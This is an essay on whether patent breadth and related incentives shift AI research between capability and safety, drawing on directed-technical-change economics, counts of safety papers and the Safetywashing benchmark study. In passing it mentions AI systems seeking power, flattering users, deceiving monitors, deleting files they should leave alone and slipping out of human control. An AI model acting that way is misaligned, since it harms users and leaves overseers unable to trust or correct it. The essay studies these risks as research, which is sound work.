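# Patent policy and the balance between AI capability research and AI safety research

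## Why would patents affect how much AI research goes into safety?

Patent policy determines which inventions qualify for a patent, how long the patent lasts and how much it covers. Governments use it mainly to encourage invention, but it may also influence which inventions people work on, since patents are worth more in some lines of research than in others. In artificial intelligence (AI), it may therefore affect the balance between capability research, which makes AI systems able to do more or to do it more cheaply, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause serious harm at a given level of capability. If profit from patents draws researchers toward one of these, changing the rules might shift some of them to the other.

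Economists have modeled how profit affects which research gets done, and people worried about advanced AI have written since 2002 about changing the order in which technologies arrive. No published model appears to connect the breadth of patents to the split between capability and safety research, so the argument has to start from the basics of both bodies of work.

### What a patent covers

For about 20 years from the date of the application, a patent holder can ask a court to stop anyone else from making, using or selling the invention, or can charge them for a licence. In exchange, the inventor publishes a description detailed enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) explains that nobody can use a patent from one country to sue over infringement in another, though the foreign patent does count as prior art (earlier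 knowledge that can block someone else's application). An inventor who would rather not publish can rely on a trade secret, which lasts as long as the knowledge stays hidden.

A patent holder's right to exclude rivals depends on the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that list the features of the invention. Roughly speaking, a rival infringes a claim only by using every feature in it, so a claim with fewer features excludes more rivals.

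Suppose, for example, that a laboratory had patented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second program learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers that the second program rates highly. If the patent claim listed all of those steps, a competitor could avoid infringing it by having another AI system compare the answers, a variant that *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A broader claim to "adjusting a model according to judgements of its answers" would cover the variant too, but an examiner would probably refuse it because older methods already fit that description.

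Lawmakers and courts can change how long a patent lasts, how much it covers, or which kinds of invention are eligible. A patent lasts at most 20 years, and in the United States it ends sooner if the holder stops paying fees. Those fees totaled $12,600 for a large company in the schedule that Calvin and Leung printed. Extra years at the end of a patent probably add little in AI, because a training method can be out of date long before its patent expires.

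Breadth is how different a rival's product or method must be to escape the patent. Economists distinguish lagging breadth, which protects against imitations that are no better than the original, from leading breadth, which protects against later inventions that improve on it. Lagging breadth would let the laboratory stop a competitor from copying human-feedback training with trivial changes, while leading breadth would let it demand a licence from whoever invented the AI-feedback version. Eligibility is whether a kind of invention can be patented at all. Software's eligibility in the United States has been unsettled since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, which made it easier to reject a software patent as an "abstract idea".

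### Capability research and safety research

Some work is clearly either capability research or safety research. Capability research includes finding ways to train an equally good model with half the computing power, or to let a model complete longer programming tasks. Safety research includes interpretability, which tries to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts people can understand, and testing systems for dangerous abilities before their developers release them.

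Human-feedback training is both safety and capability research. Researchers developed it as a safety technique, to get systems to do what people want, and it also made chatbots much more helpful. Delaney and colleagues accept that the two kinds of research have no clear boundary. This matters for patents because the owner of the hypothetical patent would have earned licence fees mostly for the helpfulness, with safety as a by-product that few customers were paying for.

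The rate of research is how much gets done in total, and its direction is how that total is divided. A reform that takes a field from 90 capability researchers and 10 safety researchers to 180 and 20 doubles the rate but leaves the direction unchanged. Whether that is an improvement is debatable, because there is twice as much safety research but, if progress is proportional to headcount, half as much time before more capable systems arrive. Most arguments for patents concern the rate, whereas steering AI research toward safety requires changing its direction. Why inventors choose one direction over another is the subject of a separate body of theory.

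### Why markets may underfund safety

One reason is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't reflected in its price. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, contrasts this with cases where markets supply safety very well. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed in their first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes, because the danger fell on paying passengers and everyone could see it. Refrigerators are a more mixed case. Manufacturers replaced ammonia with CFCs, which were safer for the households that bought the machines but damaged the ozone layer, which no buyer was paying to protect. Nielsen thinks "externality" is too simple a label for the problem, since markets also handle risks badly when they are slow, diffuse or hard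 to measure. A serious accident with an advanced AI system could be all three, and most of the people it hurt might never have been customers of the company responsible.

The other reason is spillover, the benefit that one inventor's work gives to others who do not pay for it. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* restates the standard economic argument, which goes back to Kenneth Arrow in 1962, that ideas are public goods and that a firm without some market power cannot capture the value of the ideas it originates. If a developer pays for a new safety method and publishes it, its rivals can use it for free. Bostrom points out that originators still have some motives to innovate. They have a head start while others copy, may own something that the idea makes more valuable, and can attract researchers who want to build a reputation. But these motives probably favour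 capability work, because a head start there helps sell products and, Bostrom suggests, capability work may also be a better way for researchers to show their skill.

A patent can address the spillover but not the externality. Suppose five companies build AI systems, and a new safety method would save each of them 6 (in lawsuits and lost customers, say) and save outsiders 70 if all five used it. The method would cost 10 to develop and be worth 100 to society.

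- Without a patent, the inventing company gains 6 and its rivals copy the method for nothing. Since 6 is less than 10, the company does not do the research.
- With a patent, the company can charge each of its four rivals up to 6. It gains 30 in all, and the research pays.
- If the method had cost 40 to develop, it would still have been well worth having, but no patent of any length or breadth could bring in more than 30. The outsiders who would gain the other 70 are not buying anything, so there is nobody to send the bill to.

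Even where the patent works, it does so by letting the holder charge for use of the method. If one rival valued the method at only 2, the holder would do better to keep the price at 6 and lose that customer, and the outsiders would lose the protection that rival's use would have given them.

A lot depends on how much developers themselves benefit from a safety method. Delaney and colleagues say these benefits come mainly from reputation, regulation, and the chance that the research also makes the product more useful. They counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, and the results roughly fit the idea that companies do the safety work that benefits them. Human-feedback methods, which have the most obvious commercial use, made up 39% of the papers. Only one paper was on model organisms of misalignment (small examples of deceptive AI built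 for study), and none were on risks from interactions between AI systems. But interpretability made up 24% despite having little market, and companies may have left some of their work unpublished.

The same patent rules cover capability inventions, which mostly benefit the people who pay for them. Strengthening patents in general would therefore raise the reward for both safety and capability research, and could easily raise it more for capability research.

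### How research effort divides today

Safety is a small but growing share of published AI research. In the widest recent count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted at three major machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019. Safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers), with NeurIPS 2026 still to come. The other 92% includes capability research, but also work on truthfulness and reliability, and work on fairness, which the count classifies separately. The count excludes workshop papers, preprints and company reports, where a good deal of safety research appears.

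That count contains no evidence that patents contributed to the rise. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers, and most of the recent growth came from researchers with no detected tie to the safety organisations and funders that the compilers track.

A broader definition of safety research, which includes work on bias and on how systems behave in commercial use, gives a higher figure. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI, or 12.5%, from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The share was about 15% for the companies and between 11% and 12% for the universities, so the companies do not look worse than academia on this measure. Strauss and colleagues instead criticize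 company research for focusing on the model itself and neglecting what happens after release.

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, reported a lower estimate based on headcounts. Glass.ai, a business-intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles and other public sources and identified 373 people in safety work among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimate too low but did not offer a better one, and xAI did not reply. The 11,000 includes salespeople, lawyers and other non-research staff, so 3% is not a share of research staff.

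Company publications are even harder to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) classified OpenAI's and Anthropic's blog posts and DeepMind's papers by their titles, and found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. It cautions that blog posts and papers are not equivalent units, and that the fall at Anthropic may only reflect its product teams starting to publish more.

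Older figures are now mainly of historical interest. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory put safety at 2% of AI research, and at 5% of American papers from 2017 to 2021. The Observatory's estimate is many times the conference figure for 2019, a gap that reflects differences in definitions more than differences in research. None of these counts measures money or computing power, which a change in profits caused by patents would presumably affect first.

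### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He argued that a feasible technology with large commercial value will probably get built somewhere, because a ban would need almost perfect enforcement to prevent it. The speed and order of development are easier to influence, so he proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from the dangerous ones.

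Nielsen thinks this is too dismissive of bans, which can help a good deal even if they are imperfect. He also doubts that people can agree on which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, for example, but it might make its owner more willing to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a technology worth having early, partly because it might help the world manage nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would include it today. People would likewise disagree about which inventions should qualify under a patent rule that favoured safety.

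In 2017, Bostrom asked whether AI developers should release their code and findings. A rule that discouraged patents and secrecy might reduce investment in research, or it might speed research up because inventors would not have to negotiate over other people's patents. He could not say which effect would be larger. He was more worried about competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leader cannot stop for six months to build and test a safety mechanism without giving up the lead. Faster progress would also leave less time to prepare, and greater openness would speed up safety research less than other AI research because safety researchers already share most of their work. But he judged openness about safety techniques themselves "unambiguously good", provided that it did not reveal too much other information.

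Patents are only partly the opposite of openness, because a patent holder publishes the method but withholds permission to use it. Whether patents would give a careful developer room to slow down therefore depends on whether rivals respect them. Bostrom adds that developers may hide unfinished work until it is ready to patent. Patenting safety techniques also fits poorly with the exception he makes for them, since a licence fee gives developers a reason not to use them.

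Calvin and Leung, at Oxford, argued that intellectual property can shape how a whole technology develops. Their main example was biotechnology in the 1990s, after American courts allowed patents on a wider range of biological compounds and processes. Private investment rose, and companies claimed ownership of research that would earlier have been basic academic work, and became more secretive about it. Calvin and Leung thought changes in patent law could matter as much for AI, and noted that hardly anyone had studied how. They also suggested that developers could pool their patents and license them only to companies that accept shared ethical standards.

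The biotechnology example is about how much people invested and how much they hid. It does not show money moving from one kind of research to another, as steering AI toward safety would require. Calvin and Leung also report two facts that suggest patents have little influence on what AI companies research. Commercial AI grew enormously while it was unclear whether AI methods qualified for patents, and Google and DeepMind said that they held their patents defensively and did not want to start disputes. The case for patenting safety methods depends on licence fees, which a company that never intends to sue or charge for a licence would not collect. Broader patent claims would also give such a company little reason to change what it works on.

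## What makes inventors choose one direction of research over another?

Most economic theory on this question assumes that researchers work on whatever would earn them the most. This is a simplification, since many safety researchers work at universities or live on grants, but it lets economists ask why one kind of research would pay better than another. They call the resulting theory directed technical change.

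### Prices and market size

The standard version comes from *Directed Technical Change* (2002) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. The paper describes an economy with two goods, each made by a different kind of worker using different machines. For example, university graduates might use software to make one good, while workers without degrees use assembly-line equipment to make the other. Inventors choose which kind of machine to work on, and whoever invents a machine keeps a monopoly on it forever, as if holding a patent that never expired.

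Two forces affect the choice. The price effect encourages inventions for whatever is scarce, because machines are more profitable when they make an expensive good. The market-size effect encourages inventions for whatever is plentiful, because machines are also more profitable when more people use them. If the number of graduates doubled, software for graduates would have twice as many potential users, but the good that graduates make would also become more common and therefore cheaper.

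Which effect wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, written ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between the goods when their relative price changes. At ε = 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of one good makes buyers cut their relative purchases of it by about 3%. The theory calls two goods substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If output of the graduates' good doubled relative to the other good:

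- At ε = 2, its relative price would fall by 29%. Relative spending on it would rise by 41%, so inventing for graduates would pay better than before.
- At ε = 1, its relative price would halve and relative spending would stay the same.
- At ε = 0.5, its relative price would fall by 75% and relative spending would halve. Inventors would do better to work on machines for everyone else.

This simplifies Acemoglu's model, where the key elasticity is between the two kinds of worker, but that elasticity and the one used here are always on the same side of 1. If the elasticity between workers is high enough (above 2 in the simplest case), an increase in the number of graduates leads to so much more invention for them to use that their relative pay rises.

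### Clean and dirty technology

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) applied the theory to climate change. In the paper's model, the economy uses a "clean" input, such as renewable energy, and a "dirty" one, such as fossil fuels. In each period, every scientist chooses one of the two fields, is randomly assigned a machine in that field, and has some chance of improving its quality by a fixed percentage. A 10% improvement adds 10 points to a machine rated 100 but only 1 point to a machine rated 10. Past research in a field therefore makes further research there more productive, which is a form of path dependence.

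In the model, a successful scientist gets a patent that protects against imitation for only one period. In the next period, someone else can improve the same machine without paying the earlier inventor, so the patent has, in effect, no leading breadth.

If scientists are equally likely to succeed in either field, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is roughly the ratio of clean to dirty technology, raised to the power (1 − α)(ε − 1), where α is the share of each sector's revenue spent on machines. With α at one third, ε at 3 and clean technology a tenth as advanced as dirty technology, clean research earns about 5% as much as dirty research. Scientists therefore keep improving dirty technology, which makes working on it even more attractive to later scientists, and without government intervention the economy ends in environmental disaster. If ε is below 1, the exponent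 is negative and research in the less advanced field is more profitable.

A tax on profits from dirty technology, or a subsidy for clean research, can shift research toward clean technology. Once clean technology is far enough ahead, scientists choose it without any help and the government can stop intervening. If the government waits to act, dirty technology's lead grows and the economy has to spend longer catching up.

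A temporary policy works only if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. Even if every scientist works on clean technology, growth makes people richer, and they may spend some of the extra income on the dirty input. In the model, this keeps pollution rising if ε, the elasticity of substitution, is between 1 and 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when α is one third, so the government has to intervene permanently. If the inputs are complements, Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that only an end to long-run growth can prevent disaster. They think a high ε is realistic for energy, because renewable power does the same job as fossil power if it can be stored and transported efficiently. Using less energy altogether would be a poor substitute.

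In the climate model, damage depends on the total amount of dirty input, so clean technology helps only by replacing it. AI safety research, however, can reduce harm without replacing capability. The model's conclusions about disaster therefore may not carry over to AI, though its account of what attracts researchers still might. For instance, even if safety and capability were complements, growth in capability would not have to stop as long as safety kept up.

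Acemoglu and colleagues also recommend combining a carbon tax to reduce current emissions with research subsidies to change what scientists work on. A carbon tax would discourage dirty research too, but one high enough to achieve both goals would be needlessly expensive. A change in patent law is closer to the research subsidy. It might affect which AI methods exist in ten years, but it does little about systems that companies already sell.

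### A simple version for AI

The calculation below is only an illustration, with made-up numbers and no natural unit for either safety or capability. Let C be the capability of AI systems, S their safety, and w the weight that buyers put on safety, with the weight on capability set to 1. The value that buyers get is:

V = [w S^((ε−1)/ε) + C^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

This formula combines safety and capability the way the climate model combines clean and dirty inputs, but adds a weight, w. The formula implies that buyers would give up w(S/C)^(−1/ε) units of capability for one more unit of safety.

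Assume that research is equally productive in both fields, meaning that one researcher can improve either safety or capability by the same percentage, and that inventors in both fields keep the same share of what buyers would pay. A 1% improvement in safety then contains S/C times as many units as a 1% improvement in capability. Multiplying the value of a unit by the relative number of units gives R, the private return to safety research relative to capability research:

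R = w(S/C)^((ε−1)/ε)

Safety research pays better if R is above 1. With w = 0.2 and S/C = 0.1:

| ε | Value of a unit of safety, in units of capability | Relative size of a 1% improvement in safety | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.1 | 0.043 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 | 2 |

At ε = 3, the scarcity of safety raises what buyers would pay for a unit of it from 0.2, its value if S and C were equal, to 0.43. But there is only a tenth as much safety as capability to improve, so safety research earns about 4% as much as capability research. At ε = 1, the price and market-size effects cancel out, and R equals w however far safety lags behind. At ε = 0.5, buyers get little from more capability without more safety, and a unit of safety is worth 100 times what it would be if S and C were equal. Safety research then earns twice as much as capability research, even though buyers put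 only a fifth as much weight on safety.

The exponent in R differs from the one in the climate model, where workers also move to the more advanced sector and so add to its lead. Both exponents change sign at ε = 1, so the threshold between a lead that attracts more research and one that discourages it is the same in both calculations. It is difficult to determine which value of ε suits AI.

### How long a lead lasts

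If researchers respond to these returns, S/C changes and so does R. At ε = 3, they work on capability, and R has dropped to 0.027 by the time S/C has halved to 0.05. Researchers would choose safety without a subsidy only once R passed 1, which requires S/C to reach about 11. A temporary subsidy could in principle raise S/C that far, but this would be more than a hundredfold increase. After that point nobody would do capability research, an outcome that makes sense for coal but is strange for AI.

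At ε = 0.5, researchers work on safety until S/C reaches 0.2, where R equals 1. They then divide their time so that safety and capability grow at the same rate. A temporary subsidy could push the ratio above 0.2, but the ratio would drift back once the subsidy ended, so a permanent effect would require a permanent change in incentives. Patent law is probably better suited to making a permanent change than a short, intense push, since legislatures do not rewrite it often.

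All this depends heavily on the assumption that every researcher improves a field by the same percentage. Acemoglu allowed for different degrees of path dependence, using a parameter δ. At δ = 1, research builds entirely on the past of its own field, as in the illustration so far. At δ = 0, past research in either field helps both equally. Adding δ to the formula gives:

R = w(S/C)^(δ − 1/ε)

A lead now reinforces itself only if δ is greater than 1/ε. With δ = 0 and ε = 3, R starts at 0.43. Researchers still prefer capability, but safety becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, and S/C stops falling at 0.008. A temporary subsidy would have no lasting effect in this case, because S/C would fall back to 0.008 afterwards. A temporary policy would therefore need the same path dependence that can lock in capability research in order to work.

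Estimates for cars and industrial automation suggest that path dependence is real but too weak to shut out either technology completely. No estimate seems to exist for AI. Human-feedback training, a safety technique that also improved capability, is some evidence that δ is below 1.

Path dependence can also exist within companies. Lensman (2025), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Innovation*, models established firms that are good at improving the technology they know and newcomers that prefer a new technology with more room to grow. Each firm's discoveries add to the knowledge that other firms draw on. If a few firms do most of the research, they build expertise faster, and growth is higher as long as everyone works on the same technology. But those firms also have more influence over what others work on, and can delay the new technology or prevent it from emerging. Lensman uses the model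 to explain the history of mRNA vaccines and considers what it implies for AI, where research is highly concentrated. If a safer way of building AI relied on skills that the leading companies lack, the model would give a reason to expect them to neglect it, whatever buyers were willing to pay.

### Externalities and markups

R includes only what buyers would pay and leaves out the externality, so inventors respond to a w that is too low. In the earlier example with five companies, a safety method was worth 30 to the companies using it and 100 to society. If safety in general had the same ratio, a private weight of 0.2 would correspond to a social weight of 0.67, and each value of R would be 3.3 times as high.

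| ε | R with the private weight | R with the social weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.043 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.7 |

At ε = 3 and ε = 1, capability research would still pay better even if developers had to pay for all the harm they caused. Making them pay in full would matter later, though. At ε = 3, researchers would choose safety without a subsidy once S/C reached 1.8, instead of 11. At ε = 0.5, S/C would settle at 0.67 instead of 0.2.

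These figures also count only the immediate return to research. At ε = 3, each improvement makes the next one more valuable, so a government that looked further ahead might pay for safety research well before R reached 1. This is part of the argument for research subsidies in the climate model.

Differences in markups also distort the direction of research. A markup is the amount by which a seller's price exceeds the cost of production, and a high one attracts inventors whether or not society needs more of the technology. Suppose capability inventors keep 30% of what buyers would pay and safety inventors keep only 10%, perhaps because a safety method is easier to copy. Every value of R is then a third of what it was. Patents change the share that inventors keep, so the effect of patent breadth depends on whether it changes that share more for safety or for capability.

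How much research shifts in response depends on ε. Assuming δ = 1, if the share kept by safety inventors halved relative to the share kept by capability inventors, S/C would eventually settle at half its previous level with ε = 0.5, but at a sixteenth with ε = 0.8. So if safety and capability are only weak complements, a modest difference in patent protection could have a large effect in the long run. The effect can go in either direction, so a reform that accidentally favoured capability could do a lot of damage.

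### Races and crowded fields

Inventors can choose the wrong research direction even if they receive the full social value of what they invent. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that too many researchers go into the most profitable fields, because each ignores the loss to those already there.

Their simplest example has two researchers and two problems. The capability problem is worth 30 and the safety problem is worth 10, to the inventor and to society alike. One researcher working alone on either problem has a 50% chance of solving it. Two researchers working on the same problem have only a 60% chance between them, because much of their work overlaps. Each is equally likely to win the patent.

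- If they work on different problems, the expected value is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20.
- If both work on capability, it is 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Society does better if the two researchers work on different problems. But the researcher working on safety expects to earn 5, and would expect to earn 9 after switching to capability. Only 3 of that 9 is new value. The other 6 comes from the researcher already working on capability, whose expected earnings would fall from 15 to 9.

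The total number of researchers in this model is fixed, so too many in one field leaves too few in another. A fixed total is a reasonable assumption for AI over a few years, but less so over decades, when high profits could draw more people into AI research.

Hopenhayn and Squintani think the losses over time may be much larger than in a one-period example like this. When one researcher solves a problem, everyone else working on it bears the cost of moving to a new one. Competing researchers also solve the best problems too early. A planner could leave a valuable problem for later and send some people elsewhere, but a researcher who waits will probably lose it to somebody else.

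Patents do not fix this. They reward people for solving problems, but the crowding happens because nobody owns an unsolved problem, so nobody can turn extra researchers away. In the example, doubling the inventor's reward for both problems would leave both researchers working on capability. Hopenhayn and Squintani instead suggest subsidies for less profitable fields. Governments could partly fund these subsidies with a levy on patent profits.

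Bryan and Lemus (2017) identify two other distortions in *The direction of innovation*. Firms race to finish easy, less valuable projects because a rival might finish them first. They also take on difficult projects that let them keep a larger share of the social value, even if other projects would create more of it. An AI lab could make both mistakes by rushing out a small capability improvement, then choosing a harder capability project over a safety project because customers would pay for more of the capability project's benefit.

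To correct these distortions, a policy would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but did not. Patents and prizes do not do this. If a lab patents a capability method worth 50, the patent office cannot know that the same people could have produced a safety method worth 80. According to another version of the abstract, quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), patents and prizes may even leave society worse off than no policy at all.

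The two models differ on whether the best field can attract too many researchers. As Hopenhayn and Squintani point out, Bryan and Lemus assume that researchers can switch projects at no cost and never duplicate each other's work. Under these assumptions, it is best for everyone to work on the most valuable project and move on together when it is finished, so the best field may never have too many researchers. AI research probably involves more duplication than this, because several companies are training similar language models and keeping many details secret.

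Bryan and Lemus also come closest to addressing patent breadth. According to Hopenhayn and Squintani, Bryan and Lemus study the effect of giving strong legal rights to "pioneer patents" and find that this may distort the direction of research. In the climate model, later inventors can build on earlier work for free, and in the crowding model, patents reward whoever solves a problem.

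## Are AI capability and AI safety research substitutes or complements?

The effect of a patent reform on the direction of AI research depends partly on ε, the elasticity of substitution between safety and capability. "Substitutable" has several meanings, and ε in the formula for R (the private return to safety research relative to capability research) measures only one of them.

### Three meanings of substitution

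One meaning concerns whether buyers will accept less safety in exchange for more capability, and this is the meaning ε should have in the formula. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, works twice as fast as its rival but occasionally deletes files it should have left alone. A hobbyist with good backups might choose it. A bank probably wouldn't at any speed, because it can't give the agent access to customer records. Safety and capability are substitutes for the hobbyist and complements for the bank, so the value of ε for the whole market depends on who is buying.

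Safety and capability research also compete for the same people and computing power (compute). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so chips running safety experiments aren't available to train the next model. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the compute it had secured on aligning superintelligent AI, that is, getting it to act as its developers intend. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI broke this promise. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work in 2024.

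However, we cannot infer ε from this kind of competition, because scientists in the climate model can move freely between clean and dirty technology whatever the value of ε.

Finally, a safer method may do the same job as a riskier one. A company that sells an AI chemistry tutor needs to stop it from helping anyone make a nerve agent. The company could train the model to refuse such requests, or it could try unlearning, which aims to remove the dangerous knowledge. If unlearning worked and left ordinary chemistry intact, students would hardly notice the difference, but a user who tricked the model into answering would get much less dangerous information. The two methods would be substitutes, roughly as solar and coal power are. This sense of "substitute" fits the climate model best and matters most for patents that cover a safer alternative.

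Capability and safety can be both complements and substitutes, even for a single product. A bank that uses an AI agent won't accept speed in place of safety, so the two are complements in use. But the agent's developer has to choose whether to use its chips to improve speed or safety, so the two compete for resources in development. A version of the agent that works on a copy of the bank's files might also be a near-perfect substitute for one that works on the originals.

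### Work that advances both

A single project often advances both safety and capability, as human-feedback training did, although these distinctions treat the two as separate research activities. If a project makes a model 10% more capable and 2% safer, the company can truthfully say the project improved safety, but the ratio of safety to capability (S/C) falls by about 7%.

The company also has a strong reason to prefer such projects. With the illustrative values w = 0.2 and ε = 1, a 1% gain in safety is worth a fifth as much to buyers as a 1% gain in capability. A project that makes the model 10% safer but no more capable is worth as much to them as a 2% gain in capability, while the joint project is worth as much as a 10.4% gain.

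Spillovers can also go from capability research to safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to think that safety research depends on progress in the most capable AI systems. First, more powerful systems are more relevant to study, since it is often hard to know whether results from weaker systems will still hold. Second, capable AI systems could do safety research themselves. OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, and Google DeepMind's plans also rely on future AI to help people oversee other AI.

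This argument is stronger for some kinds of safety research than for others. Proving a theorem about how AI systems pursue goals may not require a model, and researchers can do much interpretability work on small, old models. But it is hard to test whether a monitoring system can catch a deceptive AI if the available models are too weak to deceive anyone.

Safety researchers can also need frontier models without needing the frontier to move quickly. A safety team might learn more from three years with one powerful model than from three months with each of twelve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking), and they present the argument as part of that case. They expect a race to make technical safety research less likely to succeed.

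If capability research helps later safety research, that is another reason to think δ, the measure of path dependence, is below 1. But the formula assumes that spillovers are equally strong in both directions, and there's no particular reason to expect this in AI.

### The Safetywashing study

Another possibility is that much of the work called safety research is really capability research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested this by checking whether more capable models automatically score better on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure safety.

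They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are exactly reversed.

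| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33% |
| GCG | Resists an automated method of bypassing safeguards | −28% |
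| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power in text-based games | −46% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability or with the compute used in training, so a developer could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting this kind of improvement as progress on safety "safetywashing". They think companies do it for public relations and researchers to win grants. A patent rule that rewarded safety inventions would presumably give people another reason to do it.

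Small choices in measurement can change the answer. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right. Across language models, calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy when it was measured by the Brier score, a common measure of the accuracy of probabilities. The correlation was only 20% when calibration was measured by a version of the score that leaves out the part reflecting accuracy.

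The results are better evidence about benchmarks than about research. A new training method might make a model more truthful without making it more capable, and a correlation across different models would not reveal this. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can avoid the problem by testing safety methods on a fixed model, but think this norm is too weak to rely on. The negative correlations also don't all have the same cause. More capable models do badly on WMDP almost by definition, because they contain more information about every subject, including weapons.

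### What later studies found

Later studies suggest that capability is a poor guide to how safely models behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested how inclined models are to take dangerous actions and found that this correlated only weakly with their ratings from users. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, had a very high rating but was much less inclined to act dangerously than most models with higher ratings.

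*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of AI agents and found that the correlation between capability and results on its misalignment measure changed sign depending on which models were included. It was −0.45 for an original group of 21 models and +0.07 for 19 newer ones. Among models from the same developer, it averaged close to zero. After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation on one safety measure and over half on another. These figures come from only a few dozen models, but they suggest that a developer's choices matter a lot for safety and that safety isn't just a by-product of capability.

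This is compatible with the 2024 results. Ren and colleagues had already noticed that scores on tests of ethical knowledge rose with capability while scores on tests of ethical behaviour did not, and the later studies mostly concern behaviour. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also concludes that safety and capability are only partly correlated. It reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than would be expected from general improvements in capability.

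A bigger problem for the formula is that safety may not be one thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those said to measure the same capability usually ranked models similarly, while those said to measure the same aspect of safety often did not. This makes S, the formula's single number for safety, look much less reliable than C. The safety benchmarks aren't necessarily bad tests, since one aspect of safety may have several parts.

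Some measures of safety also reward capability. Researchers have usually counted a model as safe if it refuses harmful requests, but *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes newer measures that also give credit for helpfully explaining the refusal. Other capabilities can make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone cause harm. If safety is judged by whether a model has such abilities, GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2, which could not design a weapon.

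### Dividing compute between safety, capability and customers

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats safety research, capability research and serving customers as competing uses of compute. The paper models a regulator who controls how one lab divides its compute over an imagined 18 months, during which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. Initially, 50% of compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The lab's total compute doubles every six months.

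The model has three main parts:

- The speed of capability research depends on the square root of the compute it uses. Halving its share of compute would reduce its speed by 29% at first. The gap then narrows, because the slowed lab reaches later stages when it has more compute, and the period ends about four months late.
- Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces later risk. Half of this learning needs no compute of its own, because the lab can learn by studying models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.
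- The risk of losing control of AI rises with capability. With the initial division of compute it adds up to 75% over the period, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It is an assumption, and Gan also tries 25%.

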